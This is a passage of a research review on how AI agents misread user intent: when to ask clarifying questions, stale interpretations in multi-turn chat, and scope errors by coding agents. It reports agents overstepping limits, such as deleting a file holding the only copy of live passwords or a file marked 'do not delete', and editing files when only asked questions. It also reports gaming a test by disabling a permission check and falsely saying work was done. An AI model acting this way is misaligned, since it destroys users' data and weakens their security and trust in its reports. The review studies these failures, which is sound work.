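Prompting alone hasn't solved the problem, at least in small models. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried several prompts on Qwen2.5-7B with questions about financial tables. With an ordinary prompt, the model never asked for clarification. When told to ask first, it asked every time, even when the question was clear. When the prompt let it choose, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Sonnet's behaviour with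 the busy user suggests that larger models follow such prompts more intelligently, but the prompt still changed how often Sonnet asked more than it improved the questions.

### Training models to ask

Li, Wu and Meng's training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model separately for asking useful questions and for asking at the right time. In one of their examples, a simulated user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. When a prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?", the user restated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and got the right figure.

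To reward useful questions, the method compares how likely a fixed copy of the model finds the correct answer *y\** with and without the user's reply:

reward = 0.3 × [log P(y\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y\* | conversation without it)]

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21. A reply that only restates the question gives almost no reward. The copy must stay fixed because otherwise the model would score its own questions by a standard that changes as it learns. The final model's score for correct answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607 when the copy was allowed to change.

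The timing reward is +0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question and −0.3 when it doesn't. The reward is also −0.3 when the model asks about a clear question, and 0 when it answers one directly. The table shows what each reward contributed in the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rewards used, besides answer quality | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
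| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Timing only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Usefulness only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The timing reward was the main reason the model asked clarifying questions, and the usefulness reward made those questions better. But only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary.

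The size of the timing reward helps explain this. Let *p* now be the probability that a question is ambiguous. The expected reward is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for answering directly, so asking has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is more than one third. That threshold is the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the size of the reward for each use, but the threshold changes only if developers change the four values relative to one another.

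Deng, Li and colleagues presented a similar method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (ICML 2026). They trained a separate small model (1.7 billion parameters) to monitor an agent handling customer service requests and ask the user a question when the result of an action suggests that information is missing. The model's reward is the increase in the average log-probability of the user's true goal after the user's reply, or zero if it stays silent. In training, the simulated user gave information only in response to specific questions, so that the model would not be rewarded for vague ones.

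The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good helped on the retail tasks, which resembled the training tasks, but one agent's success rate on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at an intermediate limit.

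Missing information caused only a small part of the failures, though. That same agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18% when it received the user's full intention at the start. The questioner therefore produced nearly all the improvement that full information could.

CIGAsk and the method from Deng et al. both need the correct answer or goal during training, and their training used simulated users who cooperate. A real user may ignore the question, answer a different one, or not know the answer.

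### What questions cost the person

One objection to asking is that questions annoy people and waste their time. The evidence on how many questions people will tolerate comes mostly from product searches. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users answered a median of 7 questions per product and an average of 11.4, and about half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 crowd workers answered a median of 12 questions per item, taking about five seconds per question, and 71% said they would accept between 10 and 20.

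These numbers are surprisingly high but a poor guide to agents that work on their own. The crowd workers had come to answer questions, and each answer brought them closer to the product. Someone who has handed over a task and gone to do something else loses more than five seconds when the agent interrupts, and the agent may sit idle until they reply.

Careless answers do little to reduce the value of asking, at least when the questions are easy. The crowd workers answered 95% of questions correctly, were unsure about 3.5%, and got about 1.5% wrong. If the person on the sofa errand answered like this, asking would be worthwhile once a mistake was about eleven times as bad as a question, instead of nine. But asking quickly loses value as answers get worse. If one answer in ten were wrong, a mistake would have to be 90 times as bad as a question, and if more than one in nine were wrong, the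 robot would do better to act on its own guess.

Asking questions can also make people check the answers less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Some of the answers contained a planted mistake that broke one of the stated requirements. The people who were asked questions were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

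People were especially likely to miss mistakes close to what the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, a user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves. It then recommends a self-install lock that takes two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of answers with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant hadn't asked about.

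Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant's questions had made its answers fit people's preferences better. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate this from the effect of simply being asked questions. But if users accept 52% of faulty answers after questions and 39% without them, the questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the assistant's mistakes to reduce the number of faulty answers users accept.

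## How conversation history leads a model to the wrong intention

In the cooking game, "one more" makes sense only to a listener who remembers the three chopped tomatoes. But the history that explains a command also contains requests the person has since changed, and mistakes the model has made. The model has to infer which parts still apply.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a cheap Italian restaurant. The assistant looks for a table for two without asking how many people are coming, and the person then says "make it Thai". If the assistant suggests an expensive Thai restaurant, it has dropped an earlier instruction that still applied. If it suggests another Italian one, it has kept an instruction that no longer applied. If it books a table for two, it has treated its own guess as the person's instruction.

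A stale interpretation is an earlier reading of the task that still shapes the model's output after the person has corrected or replaced it. The second Italian restaurant is an example, and so is the table for two if the assistant still books it after the person mentions that four people are coming. Repeating the earlier conversation may help with a lost instruction, but it can strengthen a stale interpretation.

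### Giving a full instruction in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from standard tests into pieces. One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, and 15 models attempted each instruction ten times.

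Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 with the full instruction would typically score about 55. The models kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over just two turns was enough to lower performance.

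Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the drop to lost reliability, not lost ability. They measure both from the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

These measures are crude on four of the six tasks, where an answer is either right and scores 100 or wrong and scores 0. A model that gets an instruction right in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that gets it right in only two. The figures show that models can often still do the task on a good run, but a model could succeed much less often without its aptitude score falling.

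In another experiment, Laban and Hayashi ended some conversations with a message that repeated every piece of the instruction. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The final message contained all the information in both cases, so forgetting can't easily explain the remaining 14-point gap. Something in the earlier conversation lowered the score, most likely the model's own replies. The models often offered full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those solutions when new information arrived.

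A real system doesn't know which message will be the last, so it would have to repeat everything at every turn. Doing this raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3%. Reducing the randomness in its output didn't solve the problem either. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the full instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in one comparison with split instructions.

Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because real users may never supply all the information. But a real user who sees a wrong assumption can object to it, while their simulated user only supplied the next piece of information.

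### Whether to blame the model or the mismatch

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. In their view, guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful. The trouble is that people say little, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. It may also take the user's next fragment as approval of its last answer. They divide the model's performance into two parts:

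P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | g) · P(g | conversation)

The first factor is how well the model does the task once it knows the user's goal *g*, and the second is how well it infers that goal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's ability to do the task stays roughly constant during a conversation while its ability to infer the goal gets worse.

To test this, they had a "mediator" model rewrite the conversation as one complete request and gave the assistant only that request. Another model had written the mediator's rules after comparing failed conversations with full instructions that had worked, using five examples per task. The table shows average scores on four of the original six tasks.

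| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(GPT-5.2's four task scores for full instructions actually average 91.1%, so the 92.7% may be a slip.)

The assistant gained 20 to 24 points once it had a clear request, which supports the claim that much of the loss comes from failing to infer the request correctly. Forgetting seems to matter less, because on GPT-4o-mini a summary of the conversation raised the average only to 54.7%, and a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5%.

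The results fit less well with Liu, Zhu and colleagues' broader theory that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the goal, so a larger model couldn't recover it. In this test the user has supplied everything by the last turn, and Laban and Hayashi's models could use it when it came in one message. The benchmark also has no individual users whose habits a mediator could learn. One of the mediator's rules was to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so part of the gain probably came from removing the model's own guesses, which would also fit Laban and Hayashi's explanation. If a model can't infer a goal from sufficient evidence, that is a weakness in the model as well as a gap between user and model.

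Newer models haven't consistently done better. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the much older GPT-4o-mini when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.6% on 107 database tasks when it got all the pieces in one message and 56.1% when they came separately. In Laban and Hayashi's test, GPT-4o fell from 91.7% to 42.3% on database tasks in the same comparison. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was much smaller, but its low score with a single message suggests that the two set-ups differ in difficulty. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026.

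### How often earlier replies mislead a model

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen et al., 2026) studied real conversations, where people change the subject and react to what the assistant wrote. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply with different amounts of conversation history, and GPT-5 judged the replies.

Replacing all the assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder lowered quality only modestly, and replacing each one with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full text. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without any earlier context.

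Keeping the old replies also did some harm. Errors, made-up details or habits of style from an earlier reply turn up in a later one, which Huang, Choshen and colleagues call context pollution. For example, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later says "use t-SNE instead". The model switches to t-SNE but keeps a setting chosen for UMAP, which introduces a bug.

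Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote across 150 conversations for such cases. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), and 59 of the conversations (39%) had at least one flagged reply.

The most common form was intent override (39 cases), in which the model follows an assumption or task structure from an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. In an example from a different model, Qwen3-4B, the user asks it to "reflect" on some code and it returns a new version of the code. Incorrect code carried over from earlier replies accounted for 30 cases, and invented facts accounted for 27.

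Intent override therefore affected 5.3% of all replies. The rate at which GPT-5.2 ignored corrections would be higher, because it would count only replies to messages that corrected or changed something, and there must be fewer than 729 of those. If the 729 replies include the 150 opening ones, which had no earlier reply to copy from, excluding them would also raise the 14.3% to about 18%.

The labels are uncertain. Claude Haiku's average confidence was about 75% in each of the three main categories, and the researchers checked only some of the flagged cases by hand. The earlier replies came from the original conversations, so an older version of ChatGPT had written most of the replies that misled GPT-5.2.

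Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested whether the length of the conversation caused the errors. They took the 96 flagged cases in the three main categories and replaced the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code. None of the new answers was flagged, which suggests that length isn't to blame, but a model can't carry over an assumption from a reply that has been removed. It would have been useful to regenerate the answers with the original replies as well, since some of the errors might have disappeared by chance.

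### Hiding the outdated request from the model

A judge can see that an answer resembles an old request, but not whether the old request caused it. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, tested for causation by intervening inside the model. They used conversations about finding restaurants, hotels and attractions, in which a model has to turn the user's wishes into a database search. A language model draws on earlier text when it produces each new word, so they blocked it from drawing on the words where the user had given a particular value, such as "Italian".

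Dokme and Heck ran two small models, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, through 6,000 simulated conversations each and picked out the searches where the user had given one value and later replaced it. Qwen used the outdated value in 29 of 753 of these searches (4%) and Llama in 121 of 884 (14%). They then repeated the searches with different words hidden.

| | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stale searches fixed by hiding the outdated value | 17 of 28 (61%) | 47 of 121 (39%) |
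| Stale searches fixed by hiding random words | 3 of 28 (11%) | 8 of 121 (7%) |
| Correct searches broken by hiding the outdated value | 2 of 692 (0.3%) | 9 of 702 (1%) |
| Correct searches broken by hiding the current value | 624 of 692 (90%) | 592 of 702 (84%) |

This is good evidence that the outdated words caused many of the stale searches. It isn't a practical repair, because the researchers used annotations to identify the outdated value, and a model that could already identify it wouldn't need the repair.

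Dokme and Heck also warn that the result covers only a subset of failures and doesn't mean that stale history explains failures in general. The small models they tested had a much bigger problem with lost instructions than with stale ones. In 500 conversations, Qwen-7B left out a required detail, such as the price range, 687 times, while most of the models made between 1 and 29 searches each whose only fault was an outdated value.

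A more controlled test shows that models partly adjust when a later message replaces an earlier value. It used 214 pairs of dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair gave the same value in an early message and differed only in the last message, which either left that value unchanged or replaced it. Hiding the early value lowered the models' preference for it by an average of 14.7 units of log-probability when it still applied and 6.3 when it had been replaced. On this scale, a replaced value still had some influence, but less than half as much as one that still applied.

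### Corrections that leave traces

A model can keep acting on an earlier interpretation even when the user's correction is short, recent and explicit. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the upbeat tone meant for the board.

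Researchers created 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding, each with an ambiguous request and a clarification. They tested two Google models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the models succeeded when given the same information in different orders.

| Order | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
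| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to early commitment. If the ambiguous request comes first, the model can settle on one meaning and then treat the clarification as an addition to its answer instead of a reason to start again. They don't rule out other effects of order. But the models did worse when the clarification came last, whereas a simple preference for the latest message should have helped them.

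The problem was greatest in code, where an early assumption can determine the data format and how functions fit together. When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded on 69.3% of writing tasks but only 24.4% of coding tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated how severely the abandoned interpretation still affected each final answer. With the ordinary conversation history, the average severity score was 0.177, and only 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more. Since 57% of the answers in that condition failed, obvious leftovers can account for very few of the failures. Either milder traces cause most of the failures or the models mostly fail for other reasons.

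In a small follow-up, the researchers told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the leftover score fell from 0.100 to zero. These percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, so the improvement may be four tasks. In another small test, the leftover score was 1.20 when a model answered directly and 0.40 when it asked a question first. The score reached zero only when the model asked first and then wrote a new answer from the clarified request.

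### Dropping the assistant's replies

The simplest remedy is to delete everything the assistant has written and keep the user's messages. *Agentic Context Management* uses two tests to compare this with keeping the full history and with rebuilding the conversation, a method described below. In one test, the model receives its instructions in pieces. In the other, it has to run diagnostic checks to help a customer with a phone problem.

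| Test and history | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in pieces, full history | 60.4% | 51.3% | 60.4% |
| Instructions in pieces, replies dropped | 74.5% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Instructions in pieces, rebuilt | 77.2% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| Phone support, full history | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Phone support, replies dropped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phone support, rebuilt | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |

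When the user's messages contained the whole task, dropping the model's earlier replies from the history raised scores by 8 to 18 points. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose instructions that an earlier model had tended to fail. In phone support, however, only the agent's own turns recorded the results of the checks, so without those turns the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps.

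The same thing happens in ordinary chat when a command refers to something the assistant wrote. A model can't interpret "Sharpen sentence 2" if the draft is missing from the conversation history. In the kitchen example, "one more" would still be clear because the player had named the tomatoes, but "do that again" would not be if the agent had chosen the action itself.

### Keeping a record of the current request

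An assistant can also keep a list of what the user currently wants, such as "food: Thai, price: cheap", and update it at each turn. Dokme and Heck tested several versions of this with five models, in 1,000 simulated conversations per model. In two versions, a program discarded the search the model had written and built a new one from the list. The third version, which they call the State–Action Controller, keeps the model's search and changes only parts of it. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate which details the search should include, and takes their values from what the user said most recently.

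| Method | Searches exactly right | Correct searches left correct | Wrong searches fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Model writes the record, with ten examples | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Separately trained model writes the record | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| State–Action Controller | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |

Using a record written by the model itself made nearly half of the correct searches wrong. The controller fixed as many wrong searches as the separately trained model and made far fewer correct ones wrong. It also raised the share of successful conversations from 27.2% to 37.1%. Even when 98.3% of searches were correct, only 42.3% of conversations succeeded, so many failures had causes other than wrong searches.

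A model's record of the conversation can also make a guess look settled. When Lin and colleagues had Gemini keep a single statement of the current task, the leftover score rose from 0.177 to 0.295. With summaries of the conversation instead, the score rose from 0.177 to 0.228, although the success rate also improved from 43.2% to 48.7%. Of the summaries examined, 62.5% presented an open question as settled. The cooking agent kept only its inferred intention from one command to the next, so it could also treat a guess as settled.

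The record omits any detail that has no place on its list. If the user says "the second one you suggested", an assistant with only the record can't tell which restaurant that was. If the record keeps only the latest values, the assistant also can't interpret "go back to the area I said first", because a later value has overwritten that area. The State–Action Controller takes values only from the user's messages, so it can repair a detail only when those messages contain a usable value. In a replay of 198 omitted details where the model itself favoured the wrong value, they contained none in 112 cases.

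### Rewriting the conversation

*Agentic Context Management*, a paper from November 2026, presents AC3, a method intended to keep the useful part of the assistant's work. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that description. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the description and a restatement of the work it judged correct.

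On the 107 database tasks, rebuilding the conversation this way raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 56.1% to 75.7%, compared with 69.2% for dropping the replies. On 100 coding tasks, the score rose from 83% to 92%. A faithful summary of the conversation didn't help on the database tasks, where scores were between 47.7% and 53.3%. The summarizing model flagged no errors in 340 summaries, so it presumably kept the assistant's mistakes. One-sentence summaries did well in Huang, Choshen and colleagues' test, perhaps because they left out most of the detail and real users often needed none of it.

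Letting the separate model see the assistant's replies during the first step lowered the score from 80% to 40% on arithmetic problems and from 53% to 11% on coding tasks. Leaving the conversation unchanged scored higher (60% and 16%), and telling the model to ignore the replies didn't close the gap. These were single runs on small sets of difficult problems. The arithmetic gains are also doubtful because 47% of the descriptions in a larger test already contained the answer, and the rest brought no improvement.

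AC3 discards nearly all of what the assistant wrote. In one test, it kept only 5 of 66 passages from the assistant's replies, and none of those shown to help. If the user later asks the assistant to sharpen the second sentence of an earlier reply, it can do so only if the restatement includes that sentence. On real conversations, GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies to those written with the full history in 72% to 84% of comparisons. But the result depends on which model judges, and in one check three other models preferred the replies written after dropping the assistant's turns. On phone support tasks, rebuilding scored 7 to 12 points below using the full history, but that difference could be chance because there were only 19 tasks, each run three times.

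### Finding the turn that went wrong

The most selective remedy removes only the misunderstanding. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant records this as a flight before 6 p.m. and suggests one, which the user rejects. The assistant can tell from the rejection that something is wrong, but not which of its records caused the problem.

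Their method, Loci, gives each possible flight a probability after the rejection and then scores each record:

c = Σ b(x) · [1 − r(x)]

*b(x)* is the probability that the user wants flight *x*, and *r(x)* is 1 if the flight fits the record and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore the probability that the record rules out the flight the user wants. Suppose the records are "before 6 p.m." and "non-stop", and Loci gives 60% to a non-stop evening flight, 30% to a morning flight with a stop, and 10% to an evening flight with a stop. The time record rules out the two evening flights, so it scores 70%. The non-stop record rules out the two flights with a stop, so it scores 40%. The scores add up to more than 100% because both records are wrong if the user wants the evening flight with a stop, so its 10% is counted twice.

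Loci leaves the records alone if the highest score is low, checks the highest-scoring record with the user if the score is in the middle, and deletes that record without asking if the score is very high. In simulated conversations with the highest rate of planted errors, Loci ranked a wrong record first in 74.4% of failures, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In free-form conversations across four domains, it reached the right answer with 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative.

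Loci preserves more than the other remedies, but when it deletes a correct record, the assistant has to ask for the information again. If the user says "an hour later than that", the assistant no longer has a time to count from. The method also requires a list of possible goals and a separate record of each interpretation, which an ordinary chat model doesn't keep. And it starts only after the user has rejected a result, which is fine when the result is a suggested flight but too late when an agent has already deleted the wrong branch.

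## Acting on the wrong object or beyond what was meant

An agent that changes files and live systems has to act on the right object and to the right extent the first time, because a correction may come too late. It can make two kinds of error, sometimes in a single command. A wrong-target error is acting on an object other than the one the person meant, such as a colleague's branch. A scope error is doing more, or something more destructive, than the person meant to authorize, such as force-deleting unmerged work when the person only wanted merged branches deleted.

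### The same task in 32 wordings

UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, tests for both errors in 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels). The most precise versions give the object's full name, while vaguer ones use phrases like "the old one", which fit several objects. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

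The agents could run commands without approval. After each run, a program compared the files and services with their earlier state, and counted the run as a safe success only if the agent had performed the intended action on the intended object and done nothing more. In the table, the first name is the software that lets the model run commands, and the second is the model.

| Software and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, if it acted | Asked a question |
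|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but that counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The first range shows how risky the agent's actions were, and the second shows how often a user would have had something to repair.

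Uncertainty about the object did the most damage. When the instruction identified the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. If several objects fit the description equally well, even perfect interpretation can't identify the right one, so acting at all is a mistake. Yet agents acted in 59.5% of runs at the vaguest level, compared with 70.9% at the clearest.

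Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), although higher stakes should have made them readier to ask. The DeepSeek setup counts for more in these averages because it contributed more runs, and its rate hardly changed. Three of the other four setups showed some caution, acting 3 to 5 percentage points less often when the damage would spread. The agents may also have discounted the warning because only the wording changed, while the system they could inspect looked the same either way.

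Ji and colleagues recommend software with a built-in way for the agent to ask the user a question. They suspect that such a feature explains why Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex software as in OpenCode. But the model crossed a boundary about equally often in both. In Codex, its safe success rate was lower (15.5%, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode), and a smaller share of its runs consisted only of analysis or planning. The extra questions therefore seem to have replaced correct actions and harmless plans more than wrong actions.

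Agents asked for clarification more often as the object of a request became less certain, but not always as the action became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku's rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of vagueness about the action, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of four branches the user means, while a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about.

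The type of system also affected how often agents exceeded the intended scope. They did so in 14.4% of runs on tasks like closing issues and 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control. An edit to a routing rule can redirect traffic for services the user never mentioned, while closing the wrong issue affects only that issue.

Most of the setups used small models, and stronger ones have since replaced all of them. Each task was a single instruction with no earlier conversation, so the agents had no command history to show which branch "the old one" was. The percentages therefore poorly predict how often a current agent would go wrong partway through a project. The effect of an uncertain object is probably more general, since even a stronger model can't tell which of several equally plausible objects the user means.

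### Taking away the statement of scope

The requests in UnderSpecBench are vague about what to do. A request can also describe the main job clearly without stating its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the request didn't authorize it and it changes something or reads sensitive data.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. In another scenario, a test fails with the message "unauthorized" and the user asks the agent to make it pass. The same agent replaced the function that was supposed to check permissions with one that lets everybody through.

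To test how much the agents relied on being told the limits, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a section headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code ran both versions with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the scope statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

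The paper's abstract gives the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% as a result for Claude Code, but the model was Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. With Anthropic's own model, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent stops inferring limits and matches its actions to the text when the prompt spells out the permitted scope, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A careful human assistant would also make fewer mistakes with a list of permitted actions, because the list supplies information that the request leaves out. To test for matching, the researchers could have used scope statements that omitted an obvious limit. An agent that only matched text would cross that limit, while one that inferred what the user wanted would usually respect it.

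When the limits weren't stated, the agents still stayed within them in about four out of five scenarios. They may have inferred the limits, or they may never have had a reason to go near them. Stating a limit also didn't guarantee that an agent would obey it. In a scenario with explicit limits, GLM-4.6 deleted a file marked "do not delete" while running in a different program, OpenHands. The paired test supports the narrower conclusion that a benchmark whose prompts list the limits can't measure how well agents infer them.

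The effect was also much smaller in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which varied the wording, the files and other features at once. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't indicate the limits and 11.8% of those that stated them explicitly, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu, Zhang and colleagues regard the larger effect as an upper bound because they picked those 76 scenarios by hand. Results from the smaller set also aren't very stable, since a repeat run of MiniMax-M2.7 with no scope statement gave a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

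The software around the model made a large difference, but two benchmarks gave opposite results about which software is safer. In the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager 27.7% of the time in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 19.6% in Claude Code and 42.8% in OpenHands. It shares several authors with the first benchmark, but it counts any unrequested new or deleted file as overeager, including files the user might have welcomed. It also adds small nudges towards overreach and concentrates on the scenarios that most often produce it. Across four programs and five models, 19.51% of its 10,000 runs were overeager. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because these runs were designed to provoke the behaviour.

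The automatic judging in the first benchmark was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers upheld 19 of the 25 it flagged and found none it had missed.

### Questions mistaken for requests

An agent can exceed its scope by changing anything when the person only wanted an answer. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions that developers had made public, cut each one off partway, and had a language model play the user from there. In the "only questions" test, the simulated user asked things like "why is this slow?" and never requested a change.

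Another copy of the same model judged whether the agent had edited, created or deleted a file while answering. It flagged Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why Kimi had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail. Kimi agreed with the criticism and edited three files. When a user asked DeepSeek how feasible something was, it replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already done it.

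A human reviewer agreed with the judge in only 7 of 10 sampled sessions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.44. After weighting the sample to represent all the sessions, Lim and Neo estimated that the reviewer would uphold 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. If that rate applied equally to all three models, the counts would fall to about 17, 8 and 3, though ten sessions are far too few for a reliable correction.

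All three disagreements were about edits to comments, notes or documentation, which the reviewer considered too minor to count. Lim and Neo still counted them because their definition covers any file. The objection is reasonable if the question is how much harm the agents did, but a user who only wanted an explanation might be annoyed to find even a comment changed.

It may also have been reasonable to read some of these questions as requests. Lim and Neo used sessions in which the agent had written all the code, so the user was in the habit of leaving changes to the agent. In such a session, "why is this slow?" may well mean "make it faster". The cooking agent made the opposite mistake when it decided that "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" was not a request. When the meaning is unclear, a coding agent can usually answer the question first and then offer to make the change, which the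 user can accept with one word.

Agents also make this mistake outside tests. One developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent changed the presentation's proportions to remove the landscape format. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be landscape. The agent had treated a question as a request and also guessed wrong about which slides were the problem.

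### How often developers see a misread intention

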